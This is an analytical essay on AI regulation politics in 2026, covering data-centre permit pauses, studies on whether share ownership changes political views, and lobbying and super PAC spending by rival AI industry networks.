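Hinojosa kept to her position after the fall. That day she told CNN that Texas needed to stop building data centres until it had rules to protect communities, CBS News reports. In the second half of November she was still promising a new permit pause from 19 January, to last until the legislature passed such rules. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the governor-elect of Georgia, had promised a similar order on Wednesday, before the fall, and does not appear to have withdrawn that promise.

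At Abbott's request, the Texas environmental regulator resumed work on data-centre permits on 17 November, according to Rystad Energy. The fall in share prices may have influenced him, but he had also lost the election two weeks earlier and no longer needed the votes of people who disliked data centres. Hinojosa had called his promises to rein in developers "nothing more than an election year stunt", and the timing fits her accusation at least as well as it fits market pressure. The state's grid operator kept its own pause on large new connections, pending an audit due on 10 December.

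President Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor" of AI and that only foolish leaders would refuse data centres. His administration had already largely spared the technology industry, so his post did not change policy. Senator Sanders had called for a national moratorium. But Democrats do not take control of Congress until January, so Democratic leaders had no vote to hold or cancel in November that would show whether share prices had deterred them.

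On the Thursday that share prices fell, OpenAI made concessions to its opponents, promising to stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials and to let residents see construction plans, CBS News reports. Such promises normally take more than a few hours to prepare, so the election results are a more likely cause than that day's share prices. OpenAI's leaders were also discussing whether to reset expectations for the next year's building, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a hostile commentary.

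In the weeks after the fall in share prices, the clearest retreats came from an outgoing governor and a company. A convincing case of the market changing a policy would involve an official who still had to face voters and who dropped a restriction soon after a fall, with no other new reason to do so.

### When falling markets preceded a reversal

The US House of Representatives came closer to meeting that test in 2008. On 29 September it rejected a $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 fell by 8.8 per cent that day. Four days later the House passed an amended version by 263 votes to 171. The same people voted both times, just before an election, so their general beliefs and their districts cannot explain the change.

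The fall in share prices probably helped the bill pass the second time, but nobody can tell how many of the 58 extra votes it brought. The Senate had added higher insurance for bank deposits and a large package of tax breaks, and party leaders and both presidential candidates pressed members to support the bill. The banking system was also in danger whatever happened to share prices. Shares kept falling after the bill passed, and the S&P 500 lost about 18 per cent in the following week.

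On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries, and the S&P 500 fell about 12 per cent over the next four trading days. The decision was his alone, and on 9 April he paused most of the higher rates for 90 days, though he kept a 10 per cent tariff and raised the rate on Chinese goods. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the pause had been the plan all along, and the White House pointed to the many countries that wanted to negotiate.

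Trump's remark is better evidence than anything from November 2026, because he made the decision and mentioned the market himself. But he was talking about the bond market, where the yield on ten-year government bonds had risen from about 4 to 4.5 per cent in a few days, threatening to make government borrowing more expensive. In November 2026 that yield fell. A government can more easily ignore a one-day fall in share prices when its borrowing costs are not rising.

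A policy that nine states have separately adopted or promised is also harder to reverse. Trump could pause his tariffs with one order, and the House could vote again. Hinojosa and Bottoms had just won elections on the promise that investors disliked, and because they had not yet taken office when shares fell, they could wait to see whether prices recovered. A national halt to training would be more like the tariffs, because one president or one Congress could cancel it within days.

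The two older cases are also poor evidence of how often market reactions lead governments to reverse a policy. People remember them because a reversal followed. Share prices often fall after a government announces a policy that it then keeps, and a fair count would have to include those cases.

### The case for a slower build-out

Some economists would welcome a moderate slowdown. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and a co-author believe that AI is in a bubble, with spending far ahead of any plausible revenue. In The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, they argue that slower building would help bring spending back into line with earnings, leaving less excess to unwind if investors later lost confidence. They expect an uncontrolled crash to do considerably more damage than the collapse of internet shares after 2000,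 because both the investment and the rise in asset prices are larger this time. They would limit pauses in construction to less than a year, perhaps only six months, because many construction jobs depend on the projects.

UBS forecasts $1.4 trillion of AI investment in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. If pauses moved a tenth of that into 2028 and a crash came at the end of 2027, companies would have spent $140 billion less on projects that might never pay for themselves. Much of that money would have been borrowed, so lenders would lose less too. UBS doesn't share the view that a crash is likely, but it does think regulation may "redistribute and extend the investment cycle rather than derail it".

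If Rystad Energy is right, a new pause in Texas would delay about 2.5 per cent of expected capacity, which would restrain very little of the excess that worries Bernstein. Pauses could have a larger effect by making investors more cautious, but investors might then sell in a panic. Joe Maher of the research firm Capital Economics told clients that the midterm shock strengthened his sense that the boom was in its "final innings", CBS News reports.

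Even if a pause set off a crash, that crash might do less harm than a later one, because companies would have built and borrowed less before it. The governor who ordered the pause would still get the blame, and could defend the decision to voters only with an economist's estimate of how much worse the later crash would have been.

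## Experiments: whether owning shares changes political views

A governor who pauses data centres has more to fear from a falling market if owning shares changes what voters want from government. American conservatives have long hoped that it does. According to their "investor class" theory, people who buy shares become more right-wing, and some supported President George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their social security in shares for that reason, as Margalit and Shayo (2017) recount in *How do Markets Shape Preferences?*

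Comparing shareholders with other people cannot show whether owning shares changes political views, because those views may also influence who buys shares. *Stock market aversion?* found that moderate left-wing voters in Finland were 17 to 20 per cent less likely to own shares than moderate right-wing voters with similar incomes, wealth and education. Researchers therefore need cases in which people received shares for reasons unrelated to their politics.

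### Israel: shares and votes on peace

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) created such a case before Israel's election of March 2015. Of 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before, they randomly chose 1,036 to receive financial assets worth about $50 or $100, mostly Israeli or Palestinian shares. The other 309 received nothing. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week, and anyone who entered no decision lost that tenth. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys, and when they later asked participants what the study was about, only one mentioned the election.

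Of those offered assets, 30.9 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks, compared with 24.8 per cent of the control group. Right-wing parties received 31.2 per cent of the vote among those offered assets and 35.8 per cent in the control group. The sample contained too many centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the left gained 4.3 percentage points. A year later, people who had been offered assets were still 4.9 points more likely than the control group to say they would vote for the left, although only 943 of the original participants answered.

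Israeli share prices tended to fall when polls favoured the right, so participants might have voted to protect their investments. To check this, the researchers sold the assets of a third of the group just before the election. These people had no investments left to protect, but their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who still held assets. A $50 stake also had almost as much effect as a $100 one.

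Participants came to expect that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but didn't expect to be better off themselves. Jha and Shayo conclude that following the market changed people's view of what was good for the country. They don't rule out that larger holdings would also give people a selfish motive.

### England: one experiment, two results

*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) reports an experiment on economic attitudes in England. The researchers recruited about 2,700 adults, most of whom had never invested in shares, and gave 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks, according to their own summary on VoxEU, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. Some traded shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, and others traded assets linked to the results of American baseball teams. Another group traded shares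 with pretend money.

People who traded shares with real money moved to the right on questions such as inequality and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11 to 14 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on market regulation, which makes this the most relevant of the experiments to AI. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in shares rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24 per cent. Views on unemployment assistance did not change. The shift in economic values had largely persisted a year later.

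The six weeks of trading overlapped with the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure*, Jha (2026) uses the same experiment to study that vote and finds that people offered assets were 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points more likely to vote to remain. The result is on the edge of statistical significance, and Jha did not register his analysis in advance, although his 2016 application for ethical approval did mention Brexit. His study uses the same participants as Margalit and Shayo's, so it is not an independent replication.

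His result does help to explain theirs. The same group moved to the right on economic policy and towards remaining in the EU. Those two shifts together are hard to explain as a general move towards one party. The group was also 4.5 points more likely than the control group to say that the EU meant economic prosperity to them. As in Israel, people who followed the market seem to have given more thought to the national economy.

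The two English studies differ on whether people needed a real stake for their political views to change. Margalit and Shayo detected no effect among people trading pretend money. Jha reports that the size and direction of the stake did not drive his result, and his evidence includes 358 people whose assets gained value when British shares fell. If participants had voted for whatever made them richer, this group should have moved the opposite way from the others.

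Both findings could be right if people pay attention to real money even when the amount is small. The pretend-money group was also less likely to take up the offer to trade (61 per cent did, compared with 81 per cent of those offered ordinary British shares), so the average effect in that group would probably have been weaker anyway.

### Finland: customers who became shareholders

In 1998 and 1999, three customer-owned Finnish telephone companies went public. More than 400,000 customers received shares, and about 120,000 of them had never owned listed shares before. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compares voting in the areas these companies served with voting elsewhere, up to the 2003 parliamentary election.

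*Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, the later journal version, reports that the right-of-centre share of the vote in the affected areas rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points after the conversions. The effect was still present at the 2003 election, four to five years after the conversions, which is longer than any experiment could follow. Most recipients still held their shares after three years.

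Customers already owned these companies, so the conversion changed the form of their property much more than its value. Each customer's certificate became shares worth between €262 and €3,088, depending on the company. Kaustia and colleagues also examined whether people voted differently because they could sell their stakes more easily or had a new interest in lower taxes. They found both explanations insufficient, and suspect that owning listed shares made people pay more attention to the economy and think about political questions from an investor's point of view.

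The Finnish result is less certain than its sample of more than 2,000 postal areas suggests, because only three companies converted and one local event could have affected hundreds of these areas at once. The technology boom of the late 1990s, which was strong in Helsinki and Tampere, might have been such an event. The researchers compared areas with similar voting trends before the conversions, but that doesn't account for anything that happened to the cities afterwards.

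### Attention or wealth

If pension savings lead people to oppose AI restrictions, it may be because savers follow the market or because they have money to lose. The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation.

| Person | If attention matters | If wealth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Saver who never looks at a large index fund | Little or no change | More opposition to restrictions as AI companies grow within the fund |
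| Small investor who checks $50 of Nvidia shares every day | Views may change | Little or no change |
| Former owner who has sold all AI shares | Any change may last | Any change disappears |
| Investor who profits when AI shares fall | Moves the same way as other owners | Moves the opposite way |
| Member of a defined-benefit plan | Little or no change | Little or no change while the employer covers losses |

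The evidence so far favours attention over wealth as the explanation. Israelis whose assets the researchers had sold still voted differently, and Jha's results did not depend on whether people profited from rising or falling prices. But these experiments were much better at detecting an effect of attention than an effect of wealth. People have little reason to vote to protect $50, and someone with $100,000 in a 401(k) index fund might behave differently. Kaustia and colleagues cite one study of a much larger asset, in which squatters in Buenos Aires who received legal title to their land developed more individualist and materialist beliefs. A land title also gives a family security in its home, though, so that study doesn't isolate the effect of wealth either.

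### What carries over to AI savers

No published study appears to have tested whether owning AI shares changes people's views on AI regulation. Such a test would not be expensive. Giving 1,000 people $100 each in Nvidia shares and comparing their views with those of a control group would cost $100,000 plus the cost of the surveys.

The closest existing test of whether investing changes support for regulation concerns climate policy. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) tested whether people who invest in a climate-friendly fund feel that they have done their part and stop supporting regulation. The experiment offered people the chance to invest in such a fund shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Support for regulation did not fall and may have risen slightly. A repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results. The study was preregistered, meaning that the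 researchers committed to their analysis beforehand. But a climate-friendly fund might gain from climate regulation, whereas AI shares would probably lose value if training were halted.

Most pension savers also differ from the people in these experiments. The Israeli participants had to make a decision every week or lose money, while a 401(k) owner can ignore an index fund for decades. If the effect depends on attention, the growing weight of AI companies in pension funds has probably changed few people's politics. For example, if one voter in ten followed AI shares closely, and doing so made those voters five percentage points more likely to oppose a restriction, opposition among all voters would rise by only half a point.

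A crash could get many more savers' attention, but they might not take the industry's side. Margalit and Shayo describe a 2006 study by Jason Barabas, which found that American support for investing social security in shares rose when the stock market rose, and fell more sharply when the market fell. Someone who opens a pension statement after a fall like the one in November 2026 may conclude that AI companies are a bad place for retirement savings, and care less about protecting those companies.

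Owners who follow the market closely could still reach different conclusions about AI. They may oppose a halt to training if they think mainly about growth, but welcome some limits if they think about the risk of an accident or a crash. In Israel, cautious people changed their views more than others, apparently because they came to see the existing policy as the greater danger to the economy.

### Legislators who own shares

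Wealth is more likely to influence a legislator than a voter. A voter with $50,000 in AI shares has almost no chance of protecting them with one vote, but the chair of a congressional committee may be able to stop a bill that would reduce their value.

In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (2019), Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members of Congress with money in financial companies were more likely to support the 2008 bank rescue. In *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (2021), Jordan Carr Peterson and Christian Grose also link members' personal finances to their votes on financial regulation.

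These votes may reflect what members believe as well as what they own. A member who trusts banks may be more willing both to buy bank shares and to vote for a rescue. *Stock market aversion?* reports that left-wing politicians in Finland, like left-wing voters, were less likely to own shares. Researchers can control for party, general ideology and the industries in a member's district, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of owning bank shares from the effect of believing that banks in particular are sound.

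Following the same member before and after a sale of shares would give more convincing evidence, although members also choose when to sell. The House's reversal on the bank rescue within four days allows another test. If members who owned bank shares were more likely than others to switch from no to yes, that would suggest self-interest, though they might have switched because they understood the danger to the banks better than their colleagues did.

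Congress has held few votes that could show whether AI shares have a similar effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many of the 99 must have had money in AI companies, if only through index funds, but the vote was too lopsided for researchers to compare owners with non-owners.

Nobody can calculate exactly how much members of Congress have in AI shares. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires members to report trades in individual shares above $1,000 within 45 days, but they give values only in broad ranges. A member who reports between $100,001 and $250,000 of Nvidia shares would lose between $30,000 and $75,000 if the price fell by 30 per cent. Members do not have to file these trading reports for widely held index funds.

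Several bills would restrict stock trading by members of Congress. In July 2025 a Senate committee narrowly approved the HONEST Act, which would eventually make members give up individual shares. A House committee approved a milder bill, the Stop Insider Trading Act, in January 2026. It would stop members from buying more shares in individual companies but let them keep the shares they already own, so a member with a large holding in Nvidia would still have a reason to protect it.

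Both bills would still allow broad index funds. A member who moved $1 million from Nvidia into a fund tracking the S&P 500 would lose about $100,000 if large AI companies' shares fell by 30 per cent. If legislators respond to changes in their own wealth, the HONEST Act would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. It would reduce the conflict more if they respond mainly to companies whose share prices they follow, because an index fund gives them less reason to follow any one company.

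## Lobbying registers and election spending

Companies that would lose from a restriction can spend money on lobbyists and elections. American and European rules require them to report some of this spending, but the reports give less information about what the companies gain from it.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the US federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, who their lobbyists were, which bills and subjects they worked on, and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, state which side they took, or divide the total between bills. If a company lists one AI bill among forty tax and defence matters, outsiders can't tell from the report whether it spent $1,000 or $1 million on that bill, or whether it wanted it to pass.

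OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively the year before. Anthropic's spending was less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Meta reported about $26 million, but its lobbyists also deal with child safety, privacy and competition law.

Organisations that want to meet senior European Commission officials have to join the EU transparency register. They estimate their own annual lobbying costs and report them in bands, so small changes don't show up. The Commission also publishes lists of senior officials' meetings. But the register does not cover lobbying of national governments, which also vote on EU laws. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, added up the entries and found that the digital industry was spending about €151 million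 a year, a third more than in 2023, and that Meta spent the most, at about €10 million.

### What election filings leave out

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) collects reports on money in federal elections. AI companies' leaders and investors have mostly given to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A super PAC must report its donors, its payments and its independent expenditures, which are sums it spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

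Donors can stay anonymous by giving to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC. Nonprofits and shell companies that did not disclose their donors spent at least $1.9 billion on federal races in 2024, according to the Brennan Center, and that total leaves out much online spending. A super PAC that registers shortly before an election can delay naming its donors until after the vote. In June 2026, late filings showed that Republican money had funded committees with progressive-sounding names that promoted weak candidates in Democratic primaries, according to IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs*.

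Filings may also fail to show who ultimately received the money. Birnbaum (2026) reports a complaint to the FEC by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleging that two AI super PACs sent over 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies. Both belong to Leading the Future, the largest AI network, which says its tactics are legal. The FEC lacks the quorum to act on the complaint, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

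Adding up the reported figures can count the same money more than once. On 12 June, the super PAC Public First transferred $2 million to a sister committee, according to Transformer's *Public First*, part of a tracker built on FEC data. That money could appear as a donation to one committee, a transfer to the other and then spending on a candidate. For this reason, White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding contributions, cash and spending together.

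### The two AI networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future supports both parties and advertises on whatever subject voters care about. It has a Republican committee, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big.

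The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the Leading the Future network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its main committee had reported receiving only $75.1 million by late November, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Part of the difference may be money that donors promised but did not give. Some may also have gone to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

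Public First formed later in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future and supports stricter AI rules. Two former members of Congress lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave half of that, Scripps News reports.

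Anthropic stipulated that its first $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. This may make little difference, because the nonprofit that received the money can spend it on other work and save other donations for elections. Several Anthropic employees also gave directly to the super PACs, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

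The table compares the two networks with other large spenders in 2026.

| Spender | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, all spending | At least $54 million | Press count after the election |
| Leading the Future, independent expenditures | $37.3 million | FEC data, late November |
| Public First, all spending | More than $63 million | The group's own figure |
| Public First, independent expenditures | $26.4 million | FEC data, 1 December |
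| Meta's state committees | $65 million | Announced plans |
| Fairshake | $166 million | Press count after the election |
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Press count after the election |
| MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump | $471.2 million | Filing of 3 December |

The press counts come from NDTV Profit. The FEC figure for Public First combines the two committees covered in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. Independent expenditures exclude items such as staff costs and spending on state elections. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate for the House, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.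 Even so, public records leave much of the $37 million gap between Public First's two totals unexplained.

Meta concentrated on state politics. It planned to put $20 million into a Californian committee and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project. By 22 June, the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had recorded only $1.9 million of spending by Meta. The company may have spent more before November, but an announced budget is a poor measure of what a committee has done.

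The two AI networks spent a lot for single-issue groups but little compared with all election spending. Their combined independent expenditures equalled about 1.4 per cent of the $4.43 billion that outside groups spent this way on the 2023–24 federal elections, according to FEC (2025). Musk spent much more, though he was not campaigning only about AI. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly every statewide race.

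Final filings can change such comparisons considerably. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed a month after the vote, reports $170.7 million of spending from 15 October to 23 November, more than a third of the committee's total for the year.

### Safe seats and high win rates

By 7 November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (85 per cent), and two races were still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won. These results don't show whether the money helped, because the networks chose whom to support and many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats.

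If 40 of the 48 candidates each had a 98 per cent chance of winning without help, and the other eight each had a 25 per cent chance, the expected number of winners would be 39.2 plus 2, or about 41. A network that backed these candidates would be expected to match Leading the Future's record even if its advertisements had no effect.

Actual direct donations by AI companies and executives to candidates show the same pattern. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 14 recipients whose general elections have been decided. The Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive races are, had rated 11 of these races as favouring the candidate's party, and all 11 candidates won. The other three were Republicans in races that it rated as toss-ups or as favouring Democrats, and all three lost. In the US Senate race in North Carolina, donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat and $37,000 to the Republican,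 so they were certain to have supported the winner.

Leading the Future did worse in the competitive races, losing most of them, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its largest general-election effort was the $5.2 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This is hard to reconcile with a record of 41 wins in 48 unless Stan counted a narrower group of candidates.

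Money can still matter in a safe seat if the dominant party's primary is close, because the primary winner will almost certainly go to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it believed its money could do more to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

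Sledge's sources think Leading the Future avoided close general elections because it had underestimated public hostility to AI and data centres. They could be right, since a donor's advertisements may help in a quiet primary but become a liability once opponents draw attention to who paid for them. The network still had $34 million in its last report before the vote, so a shortage of money was not the reason.

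Primary win rates are also a weak measure of influence, because a group can back candidates who were likely to win anyway. CNBC counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still awaiting theirs. In one round of spending, the network supported Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, but Trump had already endorsed two of the three, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Public First's $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee in North Carolina had a better chance of affecting the result, because she won her primary only narrowly.

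Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma, although they want different AI laws. If he won, each could count his win as a success.

### Alex Bores's lost primary

In New York, the two networks spent on opposite sides of the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of Leading the Future's independent expenditures. Public First's Democratic committee spent $15 million supporting him, more than half of the Public First network's independent expenditures. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, in June.

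Early advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, and did not focus on AI. This suggests that Leading the Future did not expect Democratic voters in Manhattan to reject a candidate for wanting to regulate AI. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that these voters oppose AI regulation.

The result also can't show how much the spending mattered. The relationship is:

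final margin = margin without outside money − effect of attacks + effect of support

Only the final margin is observable, and it can't show how much the campaigns for and against Bores each changed the result. Suppose he lost by 5 points, an invented figure. Without either campaign, he might still have lost by 5, if their effects cancelled out. He might have won by 3, if the attacks lowered his margin by 12 points and the support raised it by 4. Or he might have lost by 15, if the attacks had no effect and the support raised his margin by 10.

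Public First's larger budget doesn't prove that money was useless. The first million dollars of advertising can introduce a candidate to voters, while the tenth million mostly reaches people who have already seen the advertisements. Attacks may also persuade more people than praise does. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to compare many similar races or run advertisements only in randomly chosen areas.

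Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other legislators as well as defeat Bores. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports tougher rules, said before the primary that members of both parties were afraid AI groups would repeat Fairshake's success. If the threat works, the network doesn't need to spend anything, so filings will understate its influence.

This threat has probably become less effective since then. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role, and he abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC, said in October that he would not give again. In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with help from Public First. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective,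 a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. Jacquez himself wants stricter regulation, but his prediction is consistent with exit polls, which found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

Helping to elect a candidate doesn't guarantee their vote. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, whom the network supported with about $1.1 million, has called for federal guardrails to make AI development careful and transparent. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it supported with nearly $600,000, is closer to its views and wants federal law to protect innovation and competitiveness. These statements don't show that the money changed anyone's mind.

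### What money buys

Research on other subjects gives better evidence of what donors gain. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and described them to the others only as constituents. Senior officials agreed to meet the visitors three to four times as often when their office had been told the visitors were donors.

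Because the offices were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that people known to be donors get more access. It doesn't show that meetings change votes, and the visitors were ordinary donors, not companies paying for millions of dollars of advertising. Still, access is especially useful to AI companies because legislators depend on these companies for much of what they know about a technical rule.

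Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder are more sceptical in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They argue that if donations reliably bought policy, companies would give much more, because government decisions are worth so much to them. They reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. But the paper predates super PACs, and floor votes are only part of what donors might influence. A donor may gain more by persuading a committee to keep a bill from reaching a vote.

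The same puzzle arises with AI. In the earlier example, a one-year halt to training reduced a company's value by about $136 billion. That company could recover the cost of a $54 million campaign by making the halt 0.04 percentage points less likely. Donors may doubt that election spending can achieve even this, or each may hope that others will pay, as Olson would predict. They may also fear a backlash, which would explain why Brockman and Conway withdrew.

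In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors studied 98 randomly chosen issues on which groups lobbied in Washington. They report that policy stayed the same on about 60 per cent of them over four years. Money only weakly predicted which side won, but defenders of existing policy had a large advantage, partly because opponents of a bill can stop it at many points.

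The Senate's 60-vote threshold helps AI companies block new federal restrictions. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop it. But the industry's main request, a federal law that overrides state AI rules, also needs 60 votes. In states that have already passed AI laws, existing policy favours restriction, and companies have to persuade Congress to override it.

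### The argument over national rules

Leading the Future argues that different rules in each state would slow American companies and help China. Its mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Hunt says national rules can still protect consumers. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, told CNBC that Congress should act urgently because AI is young but spreading quickly. Barnett gives a similar reason for the opposite policy of setting stricter limits before society depends on AI.

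The industry's strongest argument is the cost of compliance. The fifty separate state tests in the earlier example would cost a company far more than one federal test, without improving safety in proportion.

Citation Needed less charitably describes the network's aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on subjects such as consumer protection and liability. If Congress replaced state rules with weak federal ones, companies would avoid restrictions as well as duplicate rules. Critics also question the other side's motives, and Citation Needed's *Public First* reports suggestions that Anthropic supports regulation that would benefit its own business.

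A company's response to a draft law could help show whether it wants only uniform rules or also less regulation. If it wants only uniformity, it should accept a national standard as strict as the toughest state law, since one strict test is still cheaper than fifty tests. If it supports a national standard only when that standard is weak, it also wants less regulation. It may be right to want that, but it then has to defend weaker protection as well as simpler paperwork.

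### Studies of capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture regulation. Fifteen interviewees mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These figures show which channels worried a small group of experts, not how often companies succeeded. The interviews took place before Leading the Future existed.

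Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms that could allow capture and checked the list against 25 articles, then coded another 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances across all 100 articles. The most common categories were trying to shape public debate and knowledge, and avoiding laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy or interpreting them in disputed ways. The most frequent arguments for such conduct were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest.

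The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. News outlets report public conflict more than quiet meetings, so the mechanism mentioned most often may not be the most effective. A company that says a rule would slow innovation may also be correct, so counting such arguments cannot establish capture.

A third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. US agencies usually invite written comments from the public before making a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the model's accuracy against hand-coded documents.

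Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles around eight times as often. But trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Companies may therefore leave detailed legal arguments to their associations, and treating the two as separate groups will understate how much evidence industry supplies.

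Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted but did not measure what agencies accepted. They cite other research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so a comment with few citations may still succeed. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. It also covered only requests to which an agency later responded with a document such as guidance or a report, so it cannot detect influence over proposals that an agency quietly dropped. It does not cover private meetings, where a company could offer unpublished test results that no university could cite.

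## Users: what people do when access is cut or threatened

A company that opposes a restriction can also ask its customers to object. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If one in a thousand wrote to a legislator, that would be 1.2 million letters. But users become a constituency only if they value the product, lack a good substitute and blame the government for the loss, and if somebody can mobilise them cheaply.

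### How many people use AI, and what it is worth to them

More than 100 million people, about 8 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, have paid access, either through their own subscription or through their employer, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), and Anthropic reported about 40 million customers when it listed. Many people use more than one of these services, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

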